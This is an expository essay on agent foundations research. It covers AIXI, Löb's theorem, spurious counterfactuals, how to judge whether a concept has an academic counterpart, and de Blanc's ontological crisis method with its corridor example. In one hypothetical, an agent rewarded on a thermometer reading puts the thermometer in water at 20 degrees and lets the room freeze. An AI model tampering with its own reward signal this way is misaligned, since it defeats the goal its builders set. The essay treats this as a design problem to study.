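# Agent Foundations Concepts Without a Clear Academic Counterpart: Ontological Crises, the 5-and-10 Problem and Spurious Counterfactuals

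## Agent foundations and the formal ideas it uses

Agent foundations is a research program that seeks a mathematical theory of what it means for an agent to have goals, hold beliefs about its surroundings and choose among actions. It began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Researchers in the program took most of their tools from mathematical logic, probability theory and decision theory. A few of their central problems, including ontological crises, the 5-and-10 problem and spurious counterfactuals, have no obvious source in those fields.

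According to MIRI's own history, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had decided that giving such a system human values was a separate problem, and the institute began working on it. It took its present name in 2013, and its research centred on foundational mathematics until 2018. The label "agent foundations" came later than the work. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the research plan. In a note added in July 2016, MIRI explained that it would give the overview paper a new title, beginning "Agent Foundations", to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting. The team no longer works at MIRI, which announced in June 2024 that the team's members would continue as independent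 researchers (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrated the program's aim with an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon made it clear how a machine could play, by describing ideal play as a search backwards through the tree of all possible continuations. The full tree is far too large to build, but without the idea of the tree it is hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent for intelligence in general. Alex Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, compares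 the hoped-for theory to Newton's mechanics and to the mathematical definition of computation, and admits that the foundations are so far lacking. Critics doubt that the program's idealized models bear on real systems at all.

### Goals, expected utility and ontologies

A utility function assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring. Decision theory therefore weights the utility of each outcome by its probability given the action, and adds up the results. The sum is the expected utility of the action:

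EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s), with the sum running over all outcomes s.

Suppose a courier assigns a utility of 10 to an on-time delivery and 0 to a late one. If the motorway gives a 70 percent chance of arriving on time and the back road 60 percent, the expected utilities are 7 and 6, so the courier should take the motorway.

The formula requires a list of outcomes, which has to come from the agent's model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this model the agent's ontology and treats a goal as a utility function over its states. An ontology in this sense is the set of states or objects an agent uses to model its world. A chess program's ontology consists of sixty-four squares, the pieces on them and a few facts such as whose turn it is. Its utility function can reward checkmate but not a handsome chessboard, because no two states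 of the model differ in how handsome the board is.

### Dualistic and embedded agents

Textbook models of choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the program's open problems, illustrates this with Alexei, a character playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every candidate in his head in full detail. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, so choosing is simple, at least in principle. He tries each input in his mind, compares the outputs and presses the best buttons. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

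A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change, with no fixed channels between her and it. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like Emmy "embedded".

It is not obvious what choosing means for Emmy, because her action is one more fact about the world she is modelling, and only one action ever happens. Soares and Fallenstein give the simplest case of this difficulty, a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. To evaluate the actions it will not take, the agent has to picture a world in which its algorithm does something it does not actually do, and no agreed theory describes what such a world contains.

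The standard dualistic model is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI does not know what environment it faces, so it considers all computable ones, meaning those whose behaviour some computer program could generate. A program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with what it has seen, looks ahead through every sequence of actions and responses up to some horizon, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

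This construction separates the agent from the world throughout. *The World Is Bigger!*, a 2025 paper on agents computed by their environment, describes AIXI's environment as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which receives the agent's actions on one tape and writes observations and rewards on another. None of the tapes contains the agent, and none could, because AIXI is uncomputable. A program can generate each of the worlds AIXI considers, but no program can carry out AIXI's own calculation exactly, so AIXI has no hypothesis in which a machine like itself exists. Hutter accepts this description, and in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he and Wyeth call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist and make the same comparison with a person playing a video game. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues use the word "decoupled"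 for this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

AIXI's goal also remains well defined when its model of the world changes. De Blanc points out that its utility depends only on the input from its reward channel, and the set of possible inputs stays the same. However, this makes AIXI's goal about a signal, while its builders would usually care about the things the signal was meant to track.

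AIXI is still a serious theory. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, place universal AI, the theory that includes AIXI, at the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence and call it theoretically well understood. Demski and Garrabrant agree that AIXI explains how Alexei works, but they want an equally good explanation for Emmy.

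### Proofs about programs

Researchers need an exact model of reasoning to study an agent that reasons about itself, and in agent foundations they have favoured formal proof. A formal proof system consists of axioms, which are statements taken as given, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a computer can do it. It can also search for proofs by testing all possible lists in order of length.

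The best-known example is Peano arithmetic, a system of axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Kurt Gödel found a way to code symbols, statements and proofs as numbers. Graham Priest (2021), in the journal *Inference*, remarks that this should surprise nobody now that computers store text as strings of 0s and 1s. Under such a code, "there is a proof of P", which logicians abbreviate as □P, becomes a statement about numbers, and the system can prove things about it. The behaviour of a computer program can be translated into arithmetic in the same way.

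For an agent to prove things about itself, its program must have access to its own text. This sounds impossible, since a program that contained a full copy of itself would have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on for ever. Quining, a technique named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, gets round the regress. An instruction in English shows how:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

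Anyone who follows the instruction writes out an exact copy of it, including the quotation marks. This works because the same text is used twice, once as a command and once as the material the command acts on. A program built this way can print its own source code or pass it to a search for proofs about what the program does. Two programs can refer to each other by the same method.

Standard probability theory doesn't distinguish between knowing a program's text and knowing what the program will do. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box with one chute at the top, two at the bottom and a complicated contraption of levers and ramps inside. A reasoner may be unsure which contraption the box contains. But once it knows, the theory assumes it also knows where a ball will come out, however long the chain of levers. The assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes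 is called logical omniscience. Real reasoners can study the complete blueprint and still have to wait to see where the ball comes out. Demski and Garrabrant, in the web version of their survey on MIRI's site, note that if an agent's beliefs are ordinary probabilities and it knows its own source code, it should already know its own action.

### Löb's theorem

Self-reference in proof systems has a consequence that the logician Martin Löb discovered in 1955. In words: if a formal system proves that a proof of P would make P true, then it proves P. In symbols:

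□(□P → P) → □P

The theorem holds for any system strong enough to express a modest amount of arithmetic, Peano arithmetic included.

Löb's theorem surprises people because it seems that a trustworthy system should be able to prove □P → P for every P. If the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, whatever the system proves is true, so every statement of this form is true. Yet the system can prove such a statement only when it can prove P itself. By analogy, one would expect a careful bookkeeper to sign the statement "if my books record that this client has paid, then this client has paid" for every client. A bookkeeper bound by Löb's theorem could sign it only for clients whose payment the books already record.

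Löb was led to the theorem by a question from Leon Henkin that is also a simple example of it. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, which is true and unprovable if the system is consistent. Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H for which the system proves H ↔ □H. One half of this equivalence is □H → H, so by Löb's theorem the system proves H. Without the theorem, the equivalence appears to be compatible with H being either true and provable or false and unprovable.

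The proof of the theorem is short. Assume that the system proves □P → P. Gödel's technique supplies a sentence L for which the system proves L ↔ (□L → P). In the version that Priest gives, the argument then runs, with small abridgements, like this:

1. If L is provable, so is □L → P, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, then □L is provable too, because the system can verify its own proofs.
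3. Together these give □L → □P: if L is provable, P is.
4. By the assumption, □P → P. So the system proves □L → P.
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so the system proves L.
6. Having proved L, the system also proves □L, and from step 4 it obtains P.

With "true" in place of "provable", nearly the same steps as in Löb's argument produce Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Julius Caesar was a frog" seems to establish that Caesar was a frog. The usual diagnosis is that the paradox relies on an unrestricted principle about truth that logicians must give up, while Löb's argument uses □P → P only where the system has proved it. Priest finds this diagnosis problematic but does not dispute that Löb's theorem holds for standard arithmetic.

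### Reasoning from a false or impossible condition

Two more standard formal tools behave oddly when someone reasons from a false condition. One is the "if" of classical logic, called material implication, which works very well in mathematics. It defines "if A then B" as "either A is false, or B is true", so the conditional is true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. "If 7 is even, then Paris is in Japan" is therefore true, and so is "if 7 is even, then Paris is not in Japan". A proof system that has proved A false will also prove "if A then B" for every B.

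A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise, such as "If the bridge had collapsed, the train would have stopped." A sensible listener will accept some counterfactuals and reject others. A counterfactual is a counterlogical if its condition contradicts logic or mathematics, not merely the facts. One example is a claim about what would have happened if a program had returned an output that it provably does not return.

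The other piece is conditional probability, which the formula for expected utility uses. The probability of B given A is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If A has probability zero, so does "A and B", and the formula for the probability of B given A becomes 0/0, which is undefined. For example, the formula gives no value for the probability that an ordinary die shows an even number given that it shows a seven. Logic gives too many answers in this case, because every statement of the form "if A, then B" is true when A is false. An agent that is certain it will not take some action has one of these two problems when it tries to work out what that action would lead to.

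An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal, defined over the states of the old one, has no definite meaning. The 5-and-10 problem is how to get an agent that can reason about its own behaviour to take ten dollars when the alternative is five. Löb's theorem can prevent an agent that acts on proofs from doing so. This failure is a case of a spurious counterfactual, which is an estimate that undervalues an action and persists because the agent does not take that action.

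## What an academic counterpart is, and what its absence can show

It is hard to say whether these three concepts are peculiar to agent foundations without first settling what would count as finding one of them somewhere else. Shared vocabulary is a poor guide, because two fields can use one word for different things or different words for one thing. Four comparisons are more useful:

- Same question: people in the other field are trying to find out the same thing.
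- Same formal structure: the mathematics is identical once someone renames the symbols.
- Same failure: both fields describe the same way of going wrong.
- Same remedy: what solves the problem in one field would solve it in the other.

An idea in an established field is an academic counterpart of a concept, though perhaps only a partial one, if it addresses the same question, has the same structure or describes the same failure. Sharing a remedy alone is not enough, because one remedy can work for unrelated problems, as restarting a computer can fix unrelated faults.

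Suppose a librarian notices that the books in her reading room drift out of order over the years. Readers who return a book look for similar titles and put it beside them, so each misplaced book draws others to the wrong shelf. She calls this shelf drift. If M of the room's N books are out of place, the number of new misplacements each week is roughly

k × M × (N − M),

where k is a constant. An epidemiologist would recognise the formula, because in the simplest model of an infection M is the number of people who have it and N − M the number who can still catch it. The formal structure is the same. The epidemiologist's question is about illness, however, and vaccination has no obvious equivalent for books.

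A warehouse manager has more in common with the librarian. Both want to know why items are not where the catalogue lists them, both lose items that are still in the building, and both would benefit from an annual check of every shelf. But the manager treats each misplaced box as a separate clerical error, so in his model errors accumulate at a steady rate and never spread. Shelf drift therefore has partial counterparts in warehouse management and epidemiology, but neither field has the idea that misplaced stock can spread like an infection.

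Researchers who study the history of science make similar judgements when they decide whether two people made the same discovery. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) use a criterion they call functional equivalence, which holds when independent papers build on the same idea to address similar problems. They apply it to Alonzo Church's 1936 paper and Alan Turing's 1937 paper, which both reformulated Gödel's results, although Church used a notation for functions and Turing used an abstract machine. The criterion gives more weight to the question a paper addresses than to its formal structure.

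A concept can also be new, distinctive or valuable without being all three. It is new if nobody had it before, distinctive if established fields have no counterpart, and valuable if it helps people understand or solve a problem that matters. A player who works out the best chess openings for a board of seventy squares may have done something new and distinctive that helps almost nobody. Useful ideas often come from elsewhere. *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy's review of research on the subject, describes a study of technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011, which found that the people who introduced them had usually borrowed the idea from another field. A borrowed idea may be very valuable to its new field, but it is not distinctive.

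### The argument from distinctiveness

Someone might still take the lack of a counterpart as a sign that a concept is valuable. The argument needs three premises:

1. No established field had the concept.
2. The search for one was adequate.
3. Insight explains the absence better than the rival explanations do.

If all three are true, the people who came up with the concept probably noticed something real that everyone else had missed.

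Nobody can inspect every field, so the evidence for the first premise is only that people looked and found nothing. Patents give some idea of how unreliable this is. Applicants have good reason to search for earlier inventions, since an examiner will refuse a claim that is not original. Yet according to figures Clancy cites for 1.4 million US applications from after March 2001, examiners rejected 56 percent at some point for lack of novelty. Some of those applicants probably started with broad claims that they expected to narrow later. Even so, searching for academic counterparts is likely to be harder, because there is no official examiner and a counterpart may share a concept's formal structure but none of its vocabulary.

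There are several alternatives to the third premise. The problem may be an artifact of an odd formalism and disappear when a realistic assumption replaces an unrealistic one. People in other fields may have seen it, found it unimportant and written little about it. Or they may know it well under another name, in which case the first premise is false because the problem does have an academic counterpart.

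Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the choice between explanations. Suppose that only insight and artifact are left. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of the absence:

odds of insight afterwards = odds of insight before × P(absence | insight) / P(absence | artifact)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. For illustration, suppose the probability that no other field has the concept is 0.3 if it is an insight and 0.6 if it is an artifact. The first figure is lower because economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied agents and would probably have come across a real problem about them, whereas people who never use the formalism cannot run into its artifacts. The ratio is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, so on these numbers the lack of a counterpart halves the odds that the concept is an insight. Someone who began with even odds, a probability of 1/2, should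 move to odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 1/3.

Other facts could reverse this. Perhaps the problem arises only for agents that can read their own source code, and researchers elsewhere had no reason to think about such agents. They could then easily have missed an insight, and replacing 0.3 with 0.9 makes the ratio 1.5, so the absence favours insight. Or perhaps logicians have used the same formalism for decades and would have encountered any artifact it produces. Replacing 0.6 with 0.2 again makes the ratio 1.5. If the search was careless, the absence is evidence of very little, because people who look in only one or two places will probably find nothing whichever explanation is true, which puts both probabilities close to 1.

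### Discoveries that several people make

The figure of 0.3 is based on the assumption that a real insight tends to occur to more than one group of people. The sociologist Robert Merton made a well-known case for this in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), where he called a discovery that several people make independently a multiple, and one that a single person makes a singleton. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on his work, quotes him as saying that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that it is the singletons that need a special explanation. On this view, someone else would have made a singleton discovery if the first discoverer had not done so. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Another part of the case, which the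 historian John Hedley Brooke describes, is that scientists worry a great deal about priority, and would have little reason to if they did not expect someone else to make the same discovery soon.

Merton also did not think that genius explains a lasting singleton. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) described scientific geniuses as people whose discoveries others would eventually have made, though it would have taken many lesser scientists to make them all. An idea that only one group has had therefore needs some explanation other than the group's brilliance. Other people may have read the published idea before they could discover it themselves. There may have been nothing to discover. Or too few people may have been working on the problem, a possibility Merton took seriously. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions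 that are still poorly understood, because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried.

The main objection is that his evidence consisted largely of lists of multiples. Clancy points out that such lists show that independent discovery is possible but not how common it is, since the people who compile them don't count discoveries made only once. Studies that try to measure the rate find that it is low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where a public database holds almost every known protein structure, 2.9 percent of the proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

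Clancy converts these rates into the chance that an idea would stay undiscovered if its first discoverer dropped it. If someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the probability that nobody does in twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent. At 10 percent a year, it is 12 percent. The Cold War provides some examples because it separated mathematicians for so long. When contact resumed, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

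Merton's claim that discoveries come in multiples has more support if one looks only at breakthroughs. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers from 1900 to 2020 that later authors tended to cite instead of the work those papers built on, and grouped together those that had displaced the same earlier paper. They found that breakthroughs do come in multiples, but with more very large groups than Merton's model predicts. His model assumes a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. Their evidence for his central claim is fairly indirect, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. Such papers share a field with the work they displace 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent expected by chance, but sharing a field is a much weaker relation than containing the same idea.

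Clancy's conclusion is compatible with both sets of findings. Ideas that look important in advance attract many people and probably have several potential discoverers. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards attract few, and if the first person gives up, it may be a long time before anyone else finds them. In the argument from distinctiveness, replacing the illustrative 0.3 with Clancy's twenty-year figures, and keeping the 0.6 for artifacts, gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for an idea with a 10 percent annual chance of rediscovery and about 1.1 for one with a 2 percent chance. So the lack of a counterpart is substantial evidence against an idea that everyone would have wanted to find, and almost no evidence about an idea that few people had reason to look for. These ratios are rough because they ignore the possibility that someone had the idea decades earlier.

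### Results that survive a change of model

Merton also thought that multiples help to confirm a discovery, although people sometimes make the same mistake independently. The philosopher William Wimsatt developed a general account of reliable knowledge along these lines. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving, detecting or measuring it. Anyone who tests for robustness should also work out how far the agreement extends and explain where it fails.

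Wimsatt took the term from the biologist Richard Levins, who worried that it is often unclear whether a result from a mathematical model of a population depends on the model's false simplifications. It is much clearer what to ignore in a map, Levins argued, because everyone knows that the distances correspond to real distances, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only paper fibres. He proposed building several models of the same problem with different simplifications and trusting the results that all of them produced: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For the three concepts from agent foundations, the equivalent test is whether the problem persists in more realistic models of an agent.

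Wimsatt supports the idea with a calculation about error. If each step in a derivation has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, a derivation of m steps is free of error with probability (1 − p)^m. With a 1 percent risk at each step, a fifty-step derivation has only about a 60 percent chance of being free of error. But if three independent derivations of the same result each have a 40 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or about 6 percent. Adding another independent derivation lowers that chance further, even if it is no more reliable than the others.

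The account applies to concepts and objects as well as results. Corfield (2008), in *Mathematical Robustness*, quotes a broader definition from Wimsatt, which counts things as robust if they are accessible in a variety of independent ways. Corfield gives the example of Jupiter's moons, whose robustness was still in dispute when Galileo invited leading astronomers to look at the planet through his telescope. Wimsatt is dismissive of a quantity that people can reach by only one method. He borrows the term "peninsular concept" for it and compares it to a bridge that leads nowhere.

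This creates a difficulty for anyone who values a concept because no other field has it. A counterpart in economics or psychology would make the concept less original, but it would also be an independent reason to believe that the problem is real. Without one, the concept's defenders have to arrive at it in several different ways within their own field.

The main objection to Wimsatt's account is that independence is hard to obtain. Several derivations may agree only because they share a false assumption. If there is a 10 percent chance of this, adding more such derivations cannot reduce the risk of error below 10 percent. Wimsatt knew about the problem and called the result illusory robustness. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* goes further, arguing that his reasoning justifies high confidence only if the derivations meet a very strict condition of independence. Models that one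 researcher makes by varying a single assumption at a time are unlikely to meet it.

A test of robustness can also reject something real. Wimsatt describes how scientists combined many spacecraft images of Mars to average out random noise. This also removed the moon Deimos, because it was in a different place in each image. The scientists knew that Deimos existed, so they adjusted the program until it reappeared. When a problem vanishes from a more realistic model of an agent, researchers seldom already know whether the problem is real. The old model may have created it, or the new one may leave out whatever causes it in real agents.

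## Ontological crisis: a goal that the agent's new model cannot express

Suppose that people who know only classical physics build an agent to keep a region of space at a fixed temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so they define the agent's utility function in terms of that movement. The agent later finds that quantum physics predicts its observations better, and switches to a quantum model. Its utility function still takes the movements of atoms as input, but atoms are not clearly defined in the new model, which may not include them at all. As a result, the agent can no longer rank the outcomes it predicts and cannot plan.

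This example comes from de Blanc's 2011 paper, which treats the crisis as a translation problem. The agent's goal is defined in one ontology and its beliefs in another, so it needs a procedure for translating the goal. *Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, uses the term more loosely, for what any agent, "human or not", goes through when its model of reality changes. The narrower sense is more useful because a change in the model may not affect the goal. An agent whose goal concerns temperature has no crisis when it learns that its room is green and not blue.

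The temperature example also leaves some hope, because physicists kept the concept of temperature when they adopted quantum mechanics. They redefined it in terms of how the number of available quantum states grows with energy, and could show why the classical definition had worked so well. A new theory often comes with an explanation of the old theory's success, and an agent that made the discovery itself might have that explanation. De Blanc's procedure doesn't use it, because the procedure starts from only the two finished models.

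### Goals defined over percepts

Builders can avoid the problem by defining the goal over percepts, the inputs from the agent's sensors. Such a goal, like AIXI's reward-based one, stays well defined whatever the agent comes to believe about the causes of its inputs. For example, if the temperature agent's builders rewarded it whenever a thermometer read 20 degrees, its goal would still be well defined after it adopted quantum physics.

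De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, partly because the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal. For example, it could put the thermometer in a cup of water at 20 degrees and let the room freeze. He grants that humans and other animals rely on this sort of reinforcement, but not entirely. He wants the goal to be about the environment, and accepts that such a goal may need translating.

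An ontological crisis can thus happen only to an agent whose designers chose a utility function that refers to something beyond the agent's own inputs. Researchers who define every goal as a reward signal would have no occasion to notice the problem.

### Two models and a map between them

De Blanc works with a simple class of ontologies that he calls finite state models. Such a model has a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each time step, the agent outputs a motor symbol (its action), and the model moves to a state that depends on that action and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor symbol (its observation), which depends only on the current state. Both the transition and the observation may involve chance.

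The model consists of two kinds of matrix. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, in which each column corresponds to a current state and lists the probabilities of the possible next states. The output matrix A also has one column for each state, which lists the probabilities of the possible observations in that state. The old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁, can have different numbers of states. They share only the actions and observations, which de Blanc treats as fixed features of the agent's body.

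The utility function U assigns numbers to old states. To use it, the agent needs to convert each new state into old ones, so de Blanc looks for a map φ that runs backwards, from O₁ to O₀. The map is stochastic: for each new state it gives a probability distribution over the old states, and not a single answer. The translated utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

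(U∘φ)(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state), with the sum running over all old states.

If a new state corresponds with probability 0.7 to an old state worth 10 and with probability 0.3 to an old state worth 0, its utility is 7.

De Blanc wants φ to meet three conditions. First, it should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states makes no difference. Second, if the models are isomorphic (identical except for the names of their states), φ should be an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that preserves all the probabilities. Third, if the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. He admits that the second condition looks irrelevant, since nobody needs to replace a model with an identical one, but it is a special case of the third. He defends the third by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each should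 resemble reality and therefore the other.

That defence is weakest when the crisis is most severe. Two models can make nearly the same predictions about what the agent will observe and still have very different internal structures, as classical and quantum physics do. The third requirement barely constrains φ when the models are far from isomorphic, as they are in the temperature example.

Relying on structure alone also causes trouble when the models match perfectly. Suppose an agent values having a genuine letter by Darwin in a sealed box, and its model has one state in which the letter is genuine and another in which it is a perfect forgery. The two states produce the same observations, and nothing the agent does turns one into the other. The new model has the same two states under other names. Matching each state with its counterpart and swapping the two are both isomorphisms that satisfy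 all of de Blanc's requirements, but the swap would make the agent want the forgery.

### Scoring a candidate map

To find a map that is as close to an isomorphism as possible, de Blanc introduces a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new, which need not be a true inverse. He then borrows bisimulation from computer science, where it means roughly that each of two systems can imitate the other step by step. Here the agent should be able to predict what will happen in one model by translating its situation into the other, predicting there and translating the result back.

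The translated predictions will usually be imperfect, so he needs a measure of error. He uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory that compares a true probability distribution p with an approximation q:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as q gives less probability to what tends to happen. The order of the distributions matters. If a coin is fair and the approximation gives heads a 90 percent chance, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. If the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and the approximation treats it as fair, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. For a pair of matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns.

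The best pair of maps is the one that minimises the sum of four parts:

- Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ): for each action, how badly the old model predicts movements in the new one. The product on the right, read from right to left, takes a new state to old states, applies the action there and returns to new states.
- D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ): how badly the old model predicts the observations that the new one predicts.
- Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹): how badly the new model predicts movements in the old one.
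- D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹): how badly the new model predicts the old one's observations.

The paper's displayed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which would require multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The terms here follow the description in the paper's text instead.

The utility function does not appear in this sum. The agent chooses φ only for its predictive accuracy and applies it to the goal afterwards. It therefore uses the same map to translate any two goals defined on the same old model, even if one of them depends on distinctions that matter very little for prediction.

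### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on one small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that someone might, at a stretch, say it should stop one square short because the corridor is longer than it thought. He considers every other answer counterintuitive.

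His program looked for φ and φ⁻¹ by hill-climbing, a search that starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. Hill-climbing can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. The program found several of these, and de Blanc reports the best result from ten runs. Each column of the resulting φ shows how one square of the new corridor corresponds to the squares of the old one:

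| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The end squares in the new model correspond to the end squares in the old one, the squares next to them correspond to their old equivalents, and the new middle square is about equally likely to correspond to either of the old middle squares. The old utility function assigns 1 to the fourth square and 0 to the rest. After translation, the fifth square has utility 1 and the others have 0, which matches intuition.

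Even with the maps, the four-square model is a poor substitute for the five-square one. Suppose the agent is in the middle square of five and moves right, to the fourth. To predict this with the old model, it first translates the middle square into a roughly even mixture of old squares 2 and 3. Moving right turns these into old squares 3 and 4. In de Blanc's φ⁻¹, old square 3 corresponds to the new fourth square with probability 0.715 and to the middle with 0.283, while old square 4 corresponds to the right end. The translated prediction therefore gives the right end about 50 percent, the fourth square 36 percent and the middle 14 percent. Giving the correct square only 36 percent carries a penalty of about 1.5 bits in the score.

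De Blanc observes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. In his matrices, this is true of most squares but not of the middle one. An agent that starts there and translates its position into the old model and back has only a 28 percent chance of returning to the middle square, and a 36 percent chance of ending up in each of the neighbouring squares.

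### A goal with two meanings

The right end is an easy goal to translate because the agent can see it. If φ matched the new fourth square with the old right end for certain, the old model would predict that the agent sees the right end there, when in fact it sees neither end, and the divergence would be infinite. The observations therefore match the two right ends even before the movements are considered. But if the agent's sensors can identify a goal in this way, the builders could have defined it over percepts in the first place, by rewarding the agent for seeing the right end.

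A goal of standing in the third of the four squares is a harder test, because the agent sees the same thing in both middle squares. De Blanc does not work out this case, but we can calculate it from his φ. The old utilities are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the translated utilities are the third row of the matrix. The table compares this goal with de Blanc's and with a goal of being as far right as possible, whose old utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

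| Goal in the old corridor | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third square | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| As far right as possible | 0 | 1 | 1.495 | 2 | 3 |

For the last goal, the method gives the new square a value about halfway between its neighbours, which is sensible. The third-square goal is more awkward because the third square in a corridor of four is both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In a corridor of five, these are different squares, the middle one and the fourth. The method gives the fourth square full utility and the middle square half.

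A builder could want either answer. One might have a shelf two steps from the entrance on the left and want the agent to stand beside it. Another might want the agent next to an exit on the right. Before the discovery, both would have written the same utility function over the same four-square model. Any procedure that takes only the two models and the utility function as inputs must give both builders the same translation, so at least one will get an agent that prefers the wrong square. A better search or a different divergence would not help, because the inputs do not contain the information that distinguishes the two intentions.

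The value of 0.5 comes from doubt about which old square the middle corresponds to, but the agent treats it as an ordinary utility. It would be almost indifferent between the middle square for certain and a coin toss between the fourth square and the left end. The agent can stand still only by walking into an end of the corridor, so a patient agent does best by alternating between the fourth square and the middle, for an average utility of about 0.75 per step. Neither builder asked for this, since the first wanted the agent in the middle as much as possible and the second had no reason to prefer the middle to the right end.

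Checking that the agent's old preferences survive the change can miss such problems. *Extension & Universality* (2015), an essay on how agents should revise their concepts, proposes such a check. It requires that the best decision remain the best when the agent projects its new utilities back onto the old ontology using the best available map. The third-square goal passes, because projecting the new utilities back through φ⁻¹ gives the old third square 0.86, and the next highest value is 0.13. But the old ontology has only one third square, so a test there cannot show that the goal now has two meanings.

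The essay's example is a statistical model that predicts exam scores from demographic variables. Its utility function is the sum of squared errors, and adding a variable is an improvement if it reduces that sum. This works because an error is defined as the difference between a predicted and an actual score, whatever variables the model contains. The goal is close to a percept-based one and avoids a crisis for the same reason. *Extension & Universality* concedes that its general claims still need to be stated precisely.

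### Limits and early replies

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, defines it only for finite state models and says it is computationally intractable for large ones. He leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when a model is continuous. The first case is especially serious because, if the agent has new sensors, its old and new models no longer share a vocabulary.

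De Blanc also questions the distinction his approach depends on, between uncertainty about which model is correct and uncertainty about which state the world is in according to a given model. He suggests merging the two into one large model. Only some of its states would have utilities, and the agent would have to generalise from those to the rest. He adds that humans go through ontological crises too, and that researchers should find out how people reinterpret their values when this happens.

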